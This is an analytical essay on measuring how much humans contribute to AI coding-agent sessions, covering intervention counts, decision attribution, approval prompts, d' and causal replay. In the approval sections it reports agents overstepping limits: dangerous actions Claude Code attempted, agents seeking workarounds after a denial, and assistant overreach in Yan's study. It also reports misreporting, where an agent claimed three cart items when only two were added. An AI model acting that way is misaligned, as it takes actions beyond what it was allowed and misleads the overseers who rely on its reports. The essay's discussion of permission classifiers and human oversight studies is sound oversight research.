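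Their method shows why a model's initial count of interventions can be unreliable. The model's first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and a second pass removed almost half of them. In some of the discarded episodes, the model had flagged behavior it rated as inadequate, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

Many developers also edit files directly, which message counts miss. According to *SWE-Touch*, a test of how agents cope when users change the code during a session, users changed the project themselves in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Counting lines of code instead would give almost no credit to the developers in 41% of SWE-chat sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept. Yet Baumann and colleagues found that those developers pushed back about as often as everyone else.

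### Control and floundering

A person who intervenes often may be guiding the agent closely or may be lost. SWE-chat contains examples of both. In about 15% of interruptions of Claude Code, the agent's last action was the step that ends its planning stage, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all actions. These users seem to have read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed anything, which looks like close guidance. But Baumann and colleagues also inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, and one of the two most common kinds of failure was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

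Repeated corrections are just as ambiguous. In one SWE-chat session with a success rating of 10 out of 100, the user repeatedly corrected an agent that kept changing the wrong animation setting. In another, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the original request word for word. Both users intervened because the agent was performing badly, so a count of interventions would mostly measure how badly the agent performed.

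Some corrections fix a problem that the user created. Tang, Chen and colleagues examined episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intent, and traced 44% of them to a request that left out something important. In one, the developer wanted numbered pages and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. If the developer had asked for numbered pages at the start, they would have made the same decision with one fewer intervention.

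Shen and Tamkin studied how people work with AI in a trial they ran as part of an Anthropic fellowship program. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them could use an AI chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

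Anthropic reports in its summary of the trial that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in that group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

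| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
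| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The participants who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code sent between 5 and 15 queries each. They took the longest and learned the least, but they would have ranked near the top if engagement were measured by number of messages.

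The quiz doesn't measure contribution either. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it scored 86%, compared with 39% for those who delegated everything. They asked their questions after the code was written, so the questions probably improved their understanding more than they improved the program. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored lower, at 65%, but did far more of the work. A novice in an uplift study could likewise understand what the agent did without having affected it, or supply one decisive fact and understand little else.

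These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. Quick learners may have been more likely to ask questions, so the trial cannot show that asking questions caused the higher scores. The participants were also new to the library but not to programming. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and they had to insert the chatbot's code themselves.

To tell whether the human was in control or floundering, a researcher has to look at the content of each intervention and what happened next. If the human names a specific fault and the agent fixes it and moves on, that suggests control. Contradictory instructions, or a request to "try again" after every error, suggest that the human has run out of ideas. The researcher should also note whether the agent followed the previous instruction, because otherwise a patient expert working with a bad agent can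 look like a confused novice.

### How Anthropic divided the decisions

A message count stays the same whether a person settles one question or five in a sentence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, tries to count the decisions instead. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the classification inside a tool that shows researchers only aggregate results, so no researcher read the individual transcripts.

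For each session, the procedure in Anthropic's study works as follows:

1. The model lists all the meaningful decisions in the transcript.
2. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributes each decision to either the user or Claude.
4. The user's decisions of each type, divided by all decisions of that type, give the session two percentages.

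The human shares of about 70% for planning and 20% for execution are averages over the sessions. The greenhouse novice, at 60% and 5%, would be below average on both.

The procedure is simple enough for an uplift study to copy, but it assigns each decision to either Claude or the user, even when Claude suggests three approaches and the user picks one. It also has no category for decisions that came from a task brief. A version for uplift studies should therefore add the brief as a third source and mark decisions in which one party proposed and the other chose.

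Anthropic excluded sessions in which someone starts Claude Code with a single prompt and does not interact with it further, along with use through its developer kit and third-party code editors. The exclusion makes sense for a study of interactive use, but a single-prompt run is close to what a minimal operator does. The 70% figure therefore describes people who kept interacting with the agent, and it would probably be lower if the study had included single-prompt sessions.

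The study also found that a typical session had about four exchanges and that Claude took an average of about ten actions per user message. In about 2% of sessions, it took more than 100 actions per message. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Anthropic found that each message set off about five agent actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice, compared with 12 for experts. This is surprising, because novices might be expected to hand over more of the work. One plausible explanation is that an expert's instructions are complete enough for the agent to work through a long series of steps, while a novice's vague request soon produces something that needs another message.

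Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic estimates that actions per message rise by 9% with each step on its five-point scale of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), whereas the unadjusted figures of five and 12 differ by a factor of 2.4.

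The greenhouse session's ratio of 10 is closer to the figure for experts than for novices, but that does not mean its novice was nearly an expert. A trigger could get a ratio of 40 by pasting the brief into a capable agent.

### Expertise and success

The study's best-known result relates success to users' apparent expertise. The model rated expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they more often corrected Claude or were corrected by it. The rating applies to the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when telling Claude which accounting rules a Python script must enforce.

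A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved work that matched the request. A session counted as having run into trouble if the transcript contained strong evidence of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or frustration. Anthropic adjusted the success rates to compare sessions with the same type and value of work, month, subject and broad kind of user.

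| Outcome | Novice | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

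Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit. The human's knowledge still makes a substantial difference to what the pair achieves if the rating captures real expertise and that expertise causes the success, but there are good reasons to doubt both.

The same model inferred expertise and success from the same transcript. If a user asks Claude to run the tests, the model may rate that user as more expert, and if the tests pass, the session also has the hard evidence required to count as a verified success. If two users got equally good programs, the one who asked for tests would look both more expert and more successful. Anthropic raises a similar possibility about managers, who had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code. They may be more likely to say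 so when they get what they asked for.

The gap is smaller on the looser measure, with novices at 77% and more experienced users at 91–92%. This fits the idea that some of the difference in verified success comes from the evidence people leave behind, but it isn't conclusive, because there is less room for a large gap when nearly everyone succeeds at least partly.

The outcome could also influence the rating. A model that reads the whole log of a failed session may judge the user's instructions less precise than if the same instructions had worked. A researcher could test for this by having the model rate expertise from the opening message alone, which doesn't reveal the outcome. Uplift studies can do better by testing participants' knowledge of the subject before they use the agent.

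Users also choose their own tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in an analysis of coding transcripts that people use AI only where they expect it to help. Experts are probably better at predicting where it will. Anthropic's adjustments compare sessions of similar type and estimated value, but two tasks with the same market price can differ greatly in how well they suit an agent. Experts may succeed more often partly because they know what not to ask for. Participants in an uplift study can't use that skill because they have to do the assigned task.

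Task choice especially complicates the recovery figures. The work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much on average as the work in novices', so Anthropic suggests that novices may get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. This could bias the comparison in either direction. If experts face harder problems, the gap between 4% and 15% may understate how much their knowledge helps. But novices who get stuck on routine problems may be unusually confused even for novices, which would make the gap too large.

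Even a perfect measure of expertise would not show what the agent could have done with minimal direction. The agent might have finished most of the experts' tasks without further help, but few of the novices'. A randomized comparison, in which different people direct the same agent on the same task, could separate the person's effect from the task's.

The evidence that the model classified the sessions correctly is limited. When it labeled a session as creating or modifying code, automatic records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. This is a good check on the type of work, but it has little bearing on who made a decision. Anthropic reports in its appendix that the classifiers track independent records in the expected directions and agree with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. A majority could be little more than half, and two models can make the same mistake.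 Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answers.

Attribution seems to be harder than describing what happened. When two researchers independently labeled 100 episodes for Tang, Chen and colleagues, they agreed 92% of the time on whether a problem had been resolved but only 65% on what had caused it. A model matched the researchers' final labels in 96% of cases for resolution and 72% for cause. Deciding whether the user or the agent was responsible for a choice is probably more like identifying a cause.

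Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to judge every conversation will do so even when there is almost nothing to go on, and recommends allowing an answer such as "n/a". For decision shares, this means letting the model mark decisions as "unclear" and reporting how many it marked. If six of the 20 execution decisions in the greenhouse session were unclear, the novice's share could be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

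An uplift study has far fewer sessions than Anthropic had, so people can check the model's work directly. Two coders should each list the decisions in a sample of sessions before attributing any of them. If one finds 12 decisions and the other finds 30, their shares have different denominators, and good agreement on the attributions would hide the problem. Once they agree on a list, they can attribute the decisions separately and calculate kappa.

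## When an approval is a contribution

In the greenhouse session, the novice gave the agent six approvals, but a script that answers "yes" to every request would have kept the agent going just as well. The approvals were indispensable only in the sense that work stops when an agent asks for permission and resumes when someone answers. If a coder counted them as execution decisions, the novice's decision share for execution would rise from 5% to 27%.

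The software's settings give anyone at the keyboard the power to stop an action, but using that power well takes discrimination, the ability to refuse bad proposals while approving good ones. The agent-alone baseline needs a minimal operator that approves every request, because otherwise the baseline would mostly measure how soon the agent first asks for permission. An approver therefore contributes only by correctly refusing a request that this operator would approve.

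Some prompts make it nearly impossible for users to judge what they are approving. In 31 of the 290 incident reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had approved an action from a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

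### An entropy measure of human influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a formula for how much a person influences what an automated system does. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. In general:

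H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The human's causal responsibility for an outcome Z is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system finally carries out. Y is everything on the automation's side, including the information it gathers, its analysis and the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The score is 0 if Y fully determines Z, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if Z is independent of Y.

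Suppose an agent recommends 50 of 100 possible actions and advises against the other 50, and a person decides on each. Someone who always follows the advice scores 0. Someone who departs from it five times in each group still approves half of the actions, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Knowing the advice reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, which gives a score of 0.47. The formula measures the person's influence, whether helpful or harmful, so the score would be the same if those ten departures were all wise or all mistaken. A person who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would score 1.

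Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their main application, a schematic weapon system that classifies targets for an operator. They assume the operator is rational and knows how good the automation is. Under that assumption, the operator's score falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can leave someone with a formal duty but very little influence.

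The measure also needs the probabilities of the different outcomes, and it assumes that the system is stationary (roughly, its behavior follows a stable pattern) and ergodic (roughly, a long enough record shows that pattern). A novice still learning to use an agent violates the first assumption, and one session is rarely long enough to show the pattern. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times to see whether it settles.

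The result for the greenhouse session depends on how the researcher defines Z. If Z is the novice's answer, it was "yes" all six times, so H(Z) is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. If Z is the action that ran, the agent's proposals determined it every time, and the score is 0. That score describes those six cases, but it does not show what the novice would have rejected. If all six proposals were sound, the most careful expert would also have approved them. Even someone who refuses 39% of all requests has a 5% chance of approving six in a row.

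### Telling faulty proposals from sound ones

To measure discrimination, a researcher needs the person's answers to both faulty and sound proposals. Suppose a novice reviews 40 proposals, of which independent experts judge 20 faulty and 20 sound. The novice rejects three of the faulty ones and two of the sound ones.

Signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer also use, separates a reviewer's discrimination from a general tendency to say no. It supposes that each proposal gives the reviewer some impression of how bad it is, and that the reviewer refuses when the impression passes a personal threshold. The sensitivity index, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and sound proposals give, in standard deviations. Its formula is:

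d′ = z(share of faulty proposals rejected) − z(share of sound proposals rejected)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Here the proportions are 0.15 and 0.10, so d′ = −1.036 − (−1.282), or about 0.25.

A d′ of 0 would mean that the reviewer could not tell faulty proposals from sound ones. At 0.25, a reviewer shown one of each would pick out the faulty one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the novice had rejected one more sound proposal, d′ would be exactly 0.

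Rejecting more often would not help by itself. A reviewer who rejects 12 of the 20 faulty proposals and 10 of the 20 sound ones also has a d′ of about 0.25. This reviewer stops four times as many faulty proposals as the novice, but also blocks half of the sound ones.

With forty decisions, an approximate 95% interval for the novice's d′ still runs from −0.8 to 1.3, so the novice could be a moderately good reviewer who had an unlucky session. Researchers should pool decisions from many participants before concluding that novices can't tell the difference.

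### How often people refuse

Claude Code users accept nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reports an acceptance rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Most individual commands are probably harmless, which would justify a high approval rate. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may also reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving.

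Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that beginners check actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may exist because people who reach 750 sessions worked differently from the start.

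A user who approves nothing can still have influence. In some systems, Douer and Meyer's formula gives the same score to a person who must authorize each action and a person who can only abort actions, provided both would make the same choices. But the formula doesn't account for timing, and an interruption may come too late to stop a file from being deleted.

Some interruptions take more skill than others. In a sample of 500,000, Claude classified 32% as providing missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and a minimal operator could have handled some of those.

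Human approvals are also becoming rarer. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The software falls back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A log from such a session may contain no human approvals, and any approvals after a fallback involve an agent that was already having trouble. Researchers who want to study approvals will have to set the permission mode in advance.

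### Whether novices can catch a faulty action

In the largest test so far, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

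Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 it allowed, so as a second check they would have caught about 5% of what the classifier missed. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't calculate d′. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, d′ would be about 0.8.

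People without a software background did much better in a different kind of test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied participants as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Only seven of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling, but 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport.

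In another group, a model screened the actions first and passed ten of them to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants approved 46% of the overreach. A script that refused everything the model passed on would have blocked all seven cases, but also three necessary actions.

The design of the prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge proposals by an office agent. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the report from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe proposals, while others who saw a display of the user's original restriction and the combined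 effect of the agent's steps approved 24%.

The published rates allow a rough comparison.

| Reviewers | Bad proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in the invented example | 15% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 8% | 1.26 |
| Volunteers shown the combined effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 76% | 14% | 1.77 |
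| People without a software background (Yan) | 60% | 6% | 1.81 |

Yan's participants are the closest match to novices, but their score probably overstates what a novice could do in a technical uplift study. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants only had to decide whether it went beyond the assigned tasks. Recognizing that a command will corrupt a dataset takes different knowledge. Bad proposals were also common, making up seven in 18 in Yan's study and half in Hossain and colleagues' study, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session.

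Studies of finished work suggest that technical faults are harder to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily identified defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect.

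Reading the agent's account of its work can make matters worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 technology company employees use a web-browsing agent. One employee believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a shopping cart, though the cart had only two new items. In a later test, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

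### When a rare refusal matters

A reviewer who almost never refuses a request may still make a large difference if a few requests would ruin the task. Suppose each session has 20 permission requests, and one session in ten includes one request that would make success impossible. Over 100 sessions, that is ten such requests out of 2,000. A reviewer who refuses six of them and approves everything else has a refusal rate of 0.3%, yet raises the success rate by up to 6 percentage points over a script that approves everything. The gain is smaller if some of those six sessions would have failed anyway.

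Refusals in real sessions sometimes stop dangerous actions. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in its employees' sessions. Anthropic found some because an employee had denied the request, and others only because someone flagged them afterwards. The collection does not show how many similar requests employees approved.

A log can support the claim that a particular refusal mattered. In a hypothetical version of the greenhouse session, the agent could ask, after action 15, to overwrite the only copy of the temperature file with its damaged repair. The novice refuses and types "don't touch the original". The log should show the exact command and, through saved copies of the files, that no backup existed, which together establish that the request was dangerous when the novice refused it. The typed reason suggests that the refusal wasn't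 a slip or a reflex, especially if the novice had approved harmless overwrites earlier.

The log also has to show what the agent did after the refusal. If it saved its repair under a new name, the original dates were still there when the novice pointed out the day-month order after action 21. If it overwrote the file another way, the refusal achieved nothing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a denial, so this is a real possibility. A replay in which the novice says yes could then test whether the session would have failed.

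Ruinous requests are too rare to wait for. At the rate in the invented example, a study with 30 participants would produce about three. Researchers can plant them, as Anthropic did, by changing only the text of a prompt so that approving it has no effect. They should also record refusals of harmless requests, because calculating d′ requires the refusal rates for both ruinous and harmless requests. The planted requests have to be infrequent. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when bad proposals are rare, and a novice who meets one every few minutes will probably read the prompts more carefully than usual.

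## Finding the interventions that changed the outcome

In the greenhouse session, the novice told the agent that 03/04 meant 3 April, and the agent corrected its reading of the dates. Suppose the session ended with a correct plot. The log shows that the remark came before the success, but the success may not have depended on it, because the agent might have found the mistake by itself ten actions later.

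### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers usually start with the but-for test, under which an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the run would have failed without the remark about dates, the remark was a cause of the success.

The but-for test gives odd answers when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose the agent was going to check the repaired file against a calendar before finishing, and would have caught the mistake. The run would have succeeded without the novice's remark, so the remark fails the test even though it fixed the dates. Chockler and Halpern discuss a well-known puzzle of the same kind in *Responsibility and Blame*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so by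 the but-for test Suzy didn't break it.

The test also gives the wrong result when either of two inputs would have been enough on its own. Suppose the novice typed the date order and also uploaded the sensor's manual, which states it. If either had been missing, the agent would have relied on the other. The test therefore shows no effect for either input, although the run would have failed if both had been missing.

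This matters if the researcher wants to know what the novice did in the calendar session, because the but-for answer is then wrong. The same answer is right if the researcher wants to know whether a script would have done as well in the novice's place, since the agent would have recovered on its own.

### Halpern and Pearl's account

Halpern and Pearl set out a more forgiving definition in *Causes and Explanations*. It concerns actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that type. The analyst begins by listing the relevant facts and writing down how each depends on the others. For the greenhouse session with a planned calendar check, the rules could be:

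- The remark fixes the dates if the novice makes it.
- The check fixes the dates if the agent runs it and they are still wrong.
- The plot is correct if either the remark or the check fixed the dates.

An event then counts as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome must have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the event under some contingency, which is a way of holding the other facts fixed or changing them. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "the novice made the remark and sneezed" does not qualify if the remark alone meets the first two conditions.

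The contingency rule needs a safeguard, because almost any event could matter under strange enough circumstances. The safeguard requires that the outcome still occur under the contingency when the event is kept, even if the analyst resets any facts on the route from event to outcome to their actual values.

The remark passes because, if the agent never runs its check, the plot is correct with the remark and wrong without it. The check fails the safeguard, even though the plot depends on it when the novice says nothing. In the real session, the check fixed nothing because the dates were already right. If the analyst removes the remark but still assumes that the check fixes nothing, the plot comes out wrong even though the agent ran the check. Only the remark was therefore a cause.

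This verdict depends on which facts the analyst lists. In a cruder model that includes only whether the novice spoke and whether the agent ran its check, both would be causes, because the model doesn't record which one fixed the dates. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, examine this dependence on the modeler's choices and call judgments of actual causation subjective. Saved copies of the files show when the dates changed, which supports using the finer model. Researchers should still choose which facts to include before they learn how the session ended.

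The definition is also in dispute. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) describes it as by far the most influential account, but reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on it and that its creators have revised it several times. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also takes into account what is normal or typical, which is known to affect what people call a cause.

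### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern defined an event's degree of responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the circumstances needed to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that was not a cause has degree 0.

In an 11–0 election, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1.

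For the greenhouse session, suppose the agent has no check of its own and needs to learn the date order from somewhere:

| Where the agent could learn the date order | Changes needed (k) | Responsibility of the remark |
|---|---|---|
| The remark only | 0 | 1 |
| The remark or the uploaded manual | 1 | 1/2 |
| The remark, the manual or a note in the file | 2 | 1/3 |

If the backup is instead the agent's own calendar check, the remark's responsibility is again 1/2, because the analyst has to remove the check. This assumes the check would certainly have worked. If the analyst also allows a contingency in which the agent runs the check but overlooks the mistake, the remark's responsibility rises to 1. Agents do overlook mistakes, so the choice between 1/2 and 1 depends on the check's reliability, which the formula does not measure.

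These scores don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the credit, and a score of 1/2 doesn't mean that the novice did half the work. The eleven voters' scores add up to 11/6, and those of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6. If a run needed both the remark and the pasted error message, each would score 1.

The scale seems to match how people think about groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a team that had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the judgments better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each person's count was. This is a reason to expect human coders to rate responsibility in roughly this way, but it doesn't show that the ratings measure how much a novice improves an agent's chances.

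Chockler and Halpern also define blame, which depends on what the person knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This distinction is useful for analyzing lucky guesses. A novice who picks the right fault at random from ten possibilities may be fully responsible for rescuing that session, but would be unlikely to rescue the next one. The two definitions don't consider intentions, so they don't settle moral responsibility.

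All of this assumes the analyst knows the rules connecting the facts. In a real session, nobody knows whether the agent would have checked the calendar, and the same agent might check it on one run and not on the next.

### Running the session again

Replay uses an experiment instead of assumed rules. Reading the log more carefully is a weak alternative. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that when language models read transcripts of failed runs to identify the responsible step, the best method was right only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. Newer models may do better, but their answers would still be guesses about what would have happened if a step had been different.

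*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the basic method as deleting, replacing or neutralizing one event, running the session again from that point and comparing how well it turns out. For the remark about dates, the steps are:

1. Save the state just after action 21, before the novice speaks. This includes the files, the conversation, the running programs and the settings.
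2. Restore the state and continue without changing anything, to check that the copy behaves like the original.
3. Make a second version in which only the remark is missing, or in which a neutral message such as "keep going" replaces it.
4. Run many continuations of both versions with the same agent, settings and limits.
5. Score all of them by the same rule, without telling the scorer which version each came from.

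Suppose 18 of 20 continuations succeed with the remark and 9 of 20 succeed without it. The success rates are 0.90 and 0.45, a difference of 0.45. An approximate 95% interval is:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) = 0.45 ± 0.25

The interval runs from 0.20 to 0.70, so the remark very probably helped, but the improvement could be anywhere from modest to huge. Narrowing the margin of error from 0.25 to 0.10 would take about 130 continuations of each version.

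A researcher also needs to sample several continuations with the remark left in, even though the original session succeeded, because comparing against that single success can make a useless message look valuable. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time from some point onward, whatever the novice types. A researcher who removes "thanks, carry on" and compares the resulting 60% success rate with the one recorded success would credit that message with 40 percentage points. Shah describes a related problem, in which rerunning a session from an early step also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's remedy is to look for the latest step at which a new draw still changes the chance of the outcome.

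Even exact success rates would not settle whether this particular success depended on the remark. Suppose the true rates are 0.90 with the remark and 0.45 without it, and each continuation with the remark is paired with one that has the same luck but no remark. In between 45 and 55 of every 100 pairs, only the continuation with the remark would succeed. So between 50% and 61% of the successes with the remark would have needed it.

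Replacing the remark with a neutral message instead of silence tests whether the remark's content mattered. If 14 of 20 continuations succeed with "please check your work" in its place, much of the benefit may have come from making the agent look again. The success rate with the original remark would still be 20 points higher, but with only 20 continuations of each version, the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 44 points.

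Researchers can also keep a message's wording and change its stated source. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that took false claims from a model's own reasoning and attributed them, word for word, to a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If the greenhouse agent did equally well when a tool reported the date order, the fact itself would have been enough without a human supplying it.

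Removing one input at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the message and the manual both give the date order, removing either one might leave the success rate at 0.90, while removing both cuts it to 0.45. Researchers should therefore remove inputs with the same content together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because three inputs give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Researchers can instead test a sample of combinations to estimate Shapley values, which divide the credit by averaging each input's effect over the combinations.

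Replaying failed sessions is useful too. *CausalFlow* (2026) starts from failed runs and replaces single steps to find changes that turn failure into success. The same search over human messages could find a novice's harmful advice, which a study of successful sessions would miss. But testing many inputs will also produce false positives. Among 40 inputs that made no difference, about two would have a 95% interval that excludes zero, so any striking result should be checked with a fresh set of continuations.

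### Where replay breaks down

A restored state can differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position too removed the differences.

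The final scores were the same in every case, so the experiment doesn't show that such flaws change success rates. If both versions start from the same flawed copy, the comparison is still fair, though it may describe a slightly different session from the novice's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp surveyed several replay methods and found no reports of a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. Most of those methods were built to explain why agents fail, so they usually change the agent's steps rather than a human's.

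The agent also adds randomness. As Shah explains, models on a company's servers can give different answers to identical requests even at settings meant to prevent this, while a model on the researcher's own computer can give exactly the same answer each time. Small differences then grow. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the option that a web-browsing agent had chosen at its first step. At the next step, the original and altered runs made the same choice only 28% of the time. Forcing a different choice is a stronger change than deleting a message, but a researcher still can't expect two runs to match action by action, and can compare success rates over many runs instead.

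Another option is to use the same random draws for both versions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes storing the draws behind each word the model produced, then changing the user's prompt and reusing them. This should reduce the number of runs needed, but it requires control over the model's sampling, and the shared draws become harder to match up once the two texts diverge.

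The novice's later messages may not fit a changed conversation, and more runs won't solve that. After the remark about dates, the novice asked for daily averages, which makes sense in either version, but a recorded message such as "good, April looks right now" would make no sense if April were still wrong. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then sends the recorded user messages unchanged, so its estimates hold only for that fixed list of messages.

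Without the remark, a real novice might still have noticed the empty days later and mentioned them. A replay with the recorded messages rules this out, so it can overstate how much the timing of the remark mattered. Stopping all human input at the saved point avoids messages that no longer fit, but then the comparison measures the loss of everything the novice said after it. A new participant could take over in both versions, but the comparison would then measure a different person. Bringing back the original novice would be worse, because that person already knows about the dates.

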